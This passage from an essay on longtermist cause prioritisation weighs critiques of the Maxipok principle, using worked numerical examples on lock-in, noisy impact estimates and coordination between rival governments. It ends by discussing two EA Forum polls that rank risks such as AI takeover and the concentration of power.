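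Cotton-Barratt made the same complaint. He wrote that the paper suggests things to do but does not directly argue that doing them would be better in expectation than following Maxipok, or say in which cases it would be. He compared this to a "motte-and-bailey", in which someone defends a modest claim and then draws conclusions from a bolder one. The criticism is fair to the paper but less fair to MacAskill's work as a whole. His 2025 model with Trammell did try to compare the value of extra work on survival and on flourishing, although a foundation could not use it to choose which reform to support.

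At a symposium Tremlett hosted in 2025, MacAskill argued for looking for better actions anyway. When hardly anyone has worked on a problem, we know too little to be confident that progress is very difficult, so it is worth spending at least enough to find out. In the example, research that cuts the list to 50 raises the value of the foundation's best choice from 1 to 2, so the research is worth up to one unit. That justifies some research into improving the future, but not yet a large shift of money away from safety.

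### A weaker Dichotomy

Cotton-Barratt also thought that MacAskill and Assadi had chosen such a strong version of Maxipok that they had to look for an equally strong version of Dichotomy to support it. He found that version of Dichotomy implausible from the start, and guessed that Bostrom would not have endorsed it either. Bostrom's 2013 e-mail to Beckstead fits this guess, since in it he treats the division between very good and very bad futures as a matter of degree.

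Cotton-Barratt proposed a weaker claim about *harmful lock-ins*, meaning permanent arrangements that have predictable effects on the value of civilization and move it away from the best outcomes. He suggested that most of them would leave a future less than 10% as good as one without any such lock-in. They would therefore count as existential catastrophes, and preventing them would already be part of following Maxipok. He stressed the word "most" and accepted as an exception a permanent division of the universe that gives half to people who would use it well and half to people who would not. He still thought the claim could be enough to guide many decisions.

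For example, suppose there are ten possible lock-ins, all equally likely, and a future without any of them is worth 100. Nine would leave a future worth 5, and the tenth would leave one worth 50. The losses total 9 × 95 + 50 = 905, and the nine catastrophes account for 855 of that, or 94%. Someone who follows Maxipok and ignores the tenth lock-in therefore overlooks only about 6% of the expected loss.

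They may still be ignoring the best opportunity. Preventing one of the catastrophes saves 95 and preventing the tenth lock-in saves 50, so the tenth is the better target if it is more than 1.9 times as easy to prevent. It could well be, because fixing a rule for sharing out star systems might take only a few changes to a draft treaty, while a would-be dictator will resist. So under the weaker Dichotomy, Maxipok is a good guide to where most of the danger lies but is less reliable for deciding where an extra dollar does the most good.

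The claim also leaves out ways to improve a future in which no harmful lock-in occurs. MacAskill thinks surviving civilizations will achieve only 5% to 10% of what they could. Suppose there is a 20% chance of a harmful lock-in, which would make the future worth almost nothing, and futures without one are worth 10 on average. Cotton-Barratt's weaker claim is true in this case, but preventing every harmful lock-in would add only about 2 to expected value, while doubling the value of the futures without one would add 8.

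One possible reply, from Cotton-Barratt's earlier work, is that there may be few lasting ways to make such an improvement. In *Beyond Maxipok* he was "fairly sceptical" of interventions that aim at permanent effects without either preventing catastrophe or leading to good reflective governance. He thought most other stable states would stop people from reconsidering their choices later. He allowed that someone might permanently rule out certain dangers without otherwise fixing the world's direction, but guessed that this would seldom be better than reducing those dangers now. If he is right, almost everything worth doing falls under one of his two targets. But a fair division of space is hard to place under either, since it might last and still leave each group free to change its mind.

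### When to ignore a noisy estimate

Measurement error is one possible reason why a rule that leaves out part of an action's value could do better than one that counts everything. Suppose a foundation can choose between two projects, with invented numbers for their impact. *Steady* has an existential impact of 0.3 and no trajectory impact. *Hopeful* has an existential impact of 0.1, and an analyst estimates its trajectory impact at 2. If we take the estimate at face value, Hopeful is worth 2.1, seven times as much as Steady.

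But the estimate may be mostly error. Suppose that the trajectory impacts of projects like this average 0, with a standard deviation of 0.5, so about two-thirds of them fall between −0.5 and 0.5. An estimate of 2 then means that either the project is extraordinary or the analyst has made a large mistake. If both the true impacts and the errors follow bell curves, the best guess is

estimate × 0.5² ÷ (0.5² + σ²),

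where σ is the standard deviation of the analyst's errors. If σ is 10, the estimate of 2 shrinks to about 0.005. If σ is 1, it shrinks only to 0.4.

| Standard deviation of errors | Best guess of Hopeful's trajectory impact | Hopeful's total value | Steady's total value | Value lost by following Maxipok |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.005 | 0.105 | 0.3 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.054 | 0.154 | 0.3 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |
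| 1 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.1 | 0.3 | 0.8 |

Maxipok chooses Steady in every row. When errors have a standard deviation of 10, ignoring trajectory impact is harmless, and it keeps the foundation from trusting the raw estimate and choosing a project worth about a third as much. When the standard deviation is 1, ignoring trajectory impact loses two-fifths of the available value. Maxipok is no longer the better guide once the standard deviation falls below 1.5.

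Someone who shrinks every estimate correctly would choose the better project in every row, so the case for the heuristic also depends on the assumption that people won't do this. That seems reasonable, since few people know how large their own errors are, and those who propose a reform usually have a high opinion of it. A foundation may find it simpler to exclude such estimates than to argue over how far to discount each one.

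However, the example treats the existential impacts as known, when they are also uncertain, as Beckstead pointed out in 2013. If all the numbers had the same errors and the same prior spread, the formula would shrink them all by the same fraction, and Hopeful would still be estimated as seven times as valuable. Noise favours Maxipok only if effects on the quality of the future are harder to estimate than effects on survival. They probably are, since it's easier to tell whether a vaccine works against a dangerous virus than whether a constitution will do good for a million years. But the difference in difficulty may be small for dangers that have never happened, such as an AI takeover.

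The assumed spread of true impacts matters just as much. If its standard deviation were 5 instead of 0.5, an estimate of 2 with errors of 10 would shrink to 0.4 instead of 0.005. People who expect many reforms to have permanent effects should use the wider spread, so the disagreement about persistence also affects how far estimates should shrink. In Tremlett's symposium, MacAskill said that lock-in this century was quite a bit more likely than extinction, while Mogensen's gut reaction was that extinction was at least as likely as lock-in.

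Shrinking also applies to estimates of harm. If an analyst estimates that a strong world government would reduce the value of the future by 5 points out of 100, errors with a standard deviation of 10 would shrink the estimated loss to about 0.01, and a one-point gain in survival would easily outweigh it. A defender of Maxipok who wants to reject such a government has to argue that we know more about permanent authoritarian rule than those errors imply. We probably do, but the same knowledge would also make estimates of the benefits of protecting freedom more reliable.

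People could try to measure the noise instead of assuming it. A foundation might ask several analysts to estimate the same reform's impact independently. The spread of their answers would give a rough minimum for the errors, since it wouldn't capture mistakes the analysts share. Another commenter on Forethought's post suggested using economists' research on how long the effects of historical events last, and models of how successful institutions have remained stable. Such evidence covers centuries at most, but it could still show which kinds of reform tend to fade quickly.

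### Grand challenges as an alternative

As an alternative to Maxipok, *Beyond Existential Risk* proposes that people work on *grand challenges*, meaning events in which people's decisions could change the expected value of Earth-originating life by 0.1% or more. Possible examples include the rights of digital beings, the governance of space, and the institutions in place during the transition to AGI.

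The threshold is low. If humanity has an 80% chance of surviving, raising it to 80.08% increases the expected value of the future by 0.1%. All the largest existential risks qualify, as do many other events. People can use the definition to identify subjects that deserve attention, but not to choose which of two challenges to work on, because it measures only how much is at stake and not how much an extra person or dollar would achieve. It also doesn't show which decision would be better. The treatment of digital minds could easily be worth 0.1% of the future, but people would still have to work out which rights those minds should have and when.

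Maxipok at least ranks projects by how much they reduce existential risk. This ranking also requires difficult estimates, but everyone who follows the rule is trying to estimate the same quantity.

MacAskill and Assadi's advice about lock-in is more practical. They ended the paper by recommending that people replace the principle of minimizing existential risk with "avoid negative lock-in events, and improve any lock-ins that do occur". They suggested that governments could postpone irreversible decisions by agreeing to limit the computing power used for AI, writing major treaties that lapse unless the parties renew them, or temporarily banning claims on other planets and stars. To improve the lock-ins that do happen, they suggested trying to stop any single country or company from dominating the institutions that govern AGI. People could also encourage moral reflection beforehand and try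 to keep ideologues and would-be dictators from designing anything permanent.

Delay is easier to recommend than improvement because it doesn't require knowing what the best future looks like. In a podcast recorded on 6 February 2026, *Will MacAskill on why AI character matters even more than you think*, MacAskill argued against aiming at a specific utopia, since locking in today's best guesses could also lock in mistakes we cannot yet see. This fits the advice to wait, but waiting can also be dangerous. If postponing a world government leaves terrorists with a 1% chance of killing everyone, "avoid negative lock-in" gives no way to weigh that risk against the harm of acting too soon, so a decision-maker still has to compare existential impact with trajectory impact.

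Another commenter on the forum post suggested a narrower guide. If humanity avoids existential catastrophe, most of the impact people can expect to have depends on whether there is a comprehensive process of reflection about what to do with the future, and on what share of resources people use as it recommends. The commenter expected resources used without such guidance to produce very little value. For example, if there is a 50% chance of such a process, and it would direct 40% of resources, the future's expected value is 20% of its potential. Raising the chance by one percentage point adds 0.4 points, and raising the share by one point adds 0.5. This gives people two numbers to work on instead of an open-ended list. But the share can be anywhere from 0 to 100%, so the future's total value can fall between the extremes even if each use of resources is nearly perfect or nearly worthless.

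The choice between guides matters less if most good projects help with both survival and quality. A contributor to the EA Forum's *Existential Choices Debate Week* thought that such work had more leverage for improving the future than work that did little for survival. On the same forum, *jackva's quick takes* argued that few interventions differ predictably in whether they help survival or quality. If so, a foundation could use Maxipok to make a shortlist, then check whether any project on it would clearly lower the quality of futures in which humanity survives. That check would flag the strong world government. The method would still miss projects that do nothing for survival, such as some rules for dividing up space, and nobody has counted how many of the best projects are like that.

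### What rivals can agree on

A rule can also be useful because many people are willing to follow it. The commenter who made this point about the United States, China and Russia added that moving away from Maxipok "takes us more and more into pivotal-acts territory". A *pivotal act* is a drastic step by one actor that settles the situation for everyone else. If rivals can't agree on which values or institutions to make permanent, whoever cares most about the outcome may be tempted to impose their own.

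Suppose three governments are negotiating. A safety treaty would raise the chance of survival by two percentage points, which is worth 2 to each of them. A charter of values would be worth 6 by an impartial standard, but it favours one government's ideals and the others expect to lose from it. If the treaty has a 50% chance of getting all three signatures and the charter has a 5% chance, proposing the treaty has an expected value of 1 and proposing the charter has an expected value of 0.3. The charter is the better proposal only if its chance of success exceeds one in six.

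The same consideration affects charities and campaigners. OscarD commented in Tremlett's *Discussion Thread* (2025) that preventing extinction would probably have a far broader coalition behind it than making the future large and amazing. Tremlett was uneasy about shaping the future beyond making sure there is one, because visions that would have seemed unobjectionable a century ago would probably seem bad to him now. He thought most moral frameworks recommend reducing extinction risk, and had seen no other idea for shaping the future with such wide support. Another participant replied that this argument undermines itself, because if people today are right to distrust every vision of the future, perhaps they should also doubt that the future is worth saving.

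The argument from agreement supports a narrower rule than Maxipok, though. Rivals can agree that nobody should release a virus that kills everyone. They are much less likely to agree on which governments would be permanent tyrannies, which Maxipok also requires people to prevent. Bostrom also thought that preventing an existential catastrophe could justify attacking another country, a policy that rivals would be very unlikely to agree on.

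Some of the critics' proposals might also attract broad support. A government that fears losing a race to claim the stars has a reason to accept a ban on claims, whatever its values. A treaty that expires in 20 years is easier to sign than a permanent one, because each side can hope for better terms later. The difficulty of coordination is therefore an objection to choosing values for everyone now, but only a weak objection to agreeing to postpone that choice. People may also judge a concrete policy differently from the idea behind it. In the 2025 symposium, David Moss suggested that "promoting democracy" might appeal to more people than "reducing risk from AI", although early research he had been involved in did not suggest this.

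### Two polls about priorities

Two polls bear on whether people who care about the long term still accept Maxipok, but they may not settle the question. In the larger one, held from 17 to 23 March 2025, EA Forum users voted on a statement that the next available person or funder would do more good by "reducing the chance of our extinction" than by "increasing the value of futures where we survive". The organizers' notice, *Announcing*, said that anyone on the forum could place their avatar on a line from "strong disagree" to "strong agree" and add a comment. The closing post, *Best of*, showed the final vote as an image, without a count or an average.

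The statement differs from Maxipok because it is about extinction rather than existential catastrophe. A footnote made it narrower still by defining "our" as all Earth-originating intelligent life, so an AI that killed every human and built its own civilization would not count as extinction. MacAskill warned during the debate that most work on AI safety would therefore fall under "increasing the value of futures where we survive". Someone could believe that stopping AI from killing all humans was the most important task and still vote against the statement.

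Voters read the statement in different ways. William Kiely wrote in Tremlett's thread that the footnote completely changed the meaning, so he ignored it and agreed fairly strongly. Cotton-Barratt followed the footnote and disagreed, because he thought that work on existential risk from AI was nearly all about the quality of the future. He also thought the question was not very useful for deciding what to do, since much work affects both survival and quality. Jelle Donders leaned towards disagreeing but would have leaned towards agreeing if the statement had been about existential risk. Tremlett considered rewriting the footnote so that a takeover by AI without consciousness or moral value would count as extinction. Cotton-Barratt objected that people would then have to decide which minds matter before they could say what extinction was.

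Many votes also depended on what people thought they could achieve, and people with incompatible beliefs could choose the same position on the line. The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris said that improving good futures was probably more important but much less tractable. Another voter accepted that going from 98% to 99% of the possible value is worth as much as going from 0 to 1%, but thought that few effects besides extinction would last. Both agreed with the statement but rejected the idea that all surviving futures are about equally good. Others disagreed with the statement because they expected the future to contain more suffering than happiness.

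MacAskill ran the smaller poll at the Existential Security Summit in February 2026, and reported it in a comment on Hutchinson's post. He asked people to imagine allocating a highly capable person who could work productively on anything, and to rank nine areas. He warned that only 16 people had answered and that they were probably not typical of those attending. The combined ranking was:

1. AI-enabled concentration of human power
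2. Misaligned, power-seeking AI
3. AI's effects on knowledge, coordination and decision-making, tied with governance after AGI
5. Biological risks
6. The character of AI systems
7. The wellbeing and rights of AI systems
8. Acausal trade, meaning cooperation between agents who cannot communicate or affect one another
9. Space governance

MacAskill offered this ranking as some evidence for Hutchinson's impression that longtermists had shifted their attention away from extinction. Its top two entries, permanent dictatorship and AI takeover, are compatible with Maxipok because both can be existential catastrophes. The two areas that most clearly fit the critics' case, AI rights and space governance, came seventh and last.

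The question was also about where one more person should work, which depends on how many people already work in each area. MacAskill estimated that people concerned with AI safety and effective altruism put perhaps 10 to 100 times as much money and labour into AI safety as into preventing extreme concentrations of power. A follower of Maxipok who thought AI takeover was five times as likely as concentration of power to cause an existential catastrophe could still send the next person to work on the latter, because so few people do.
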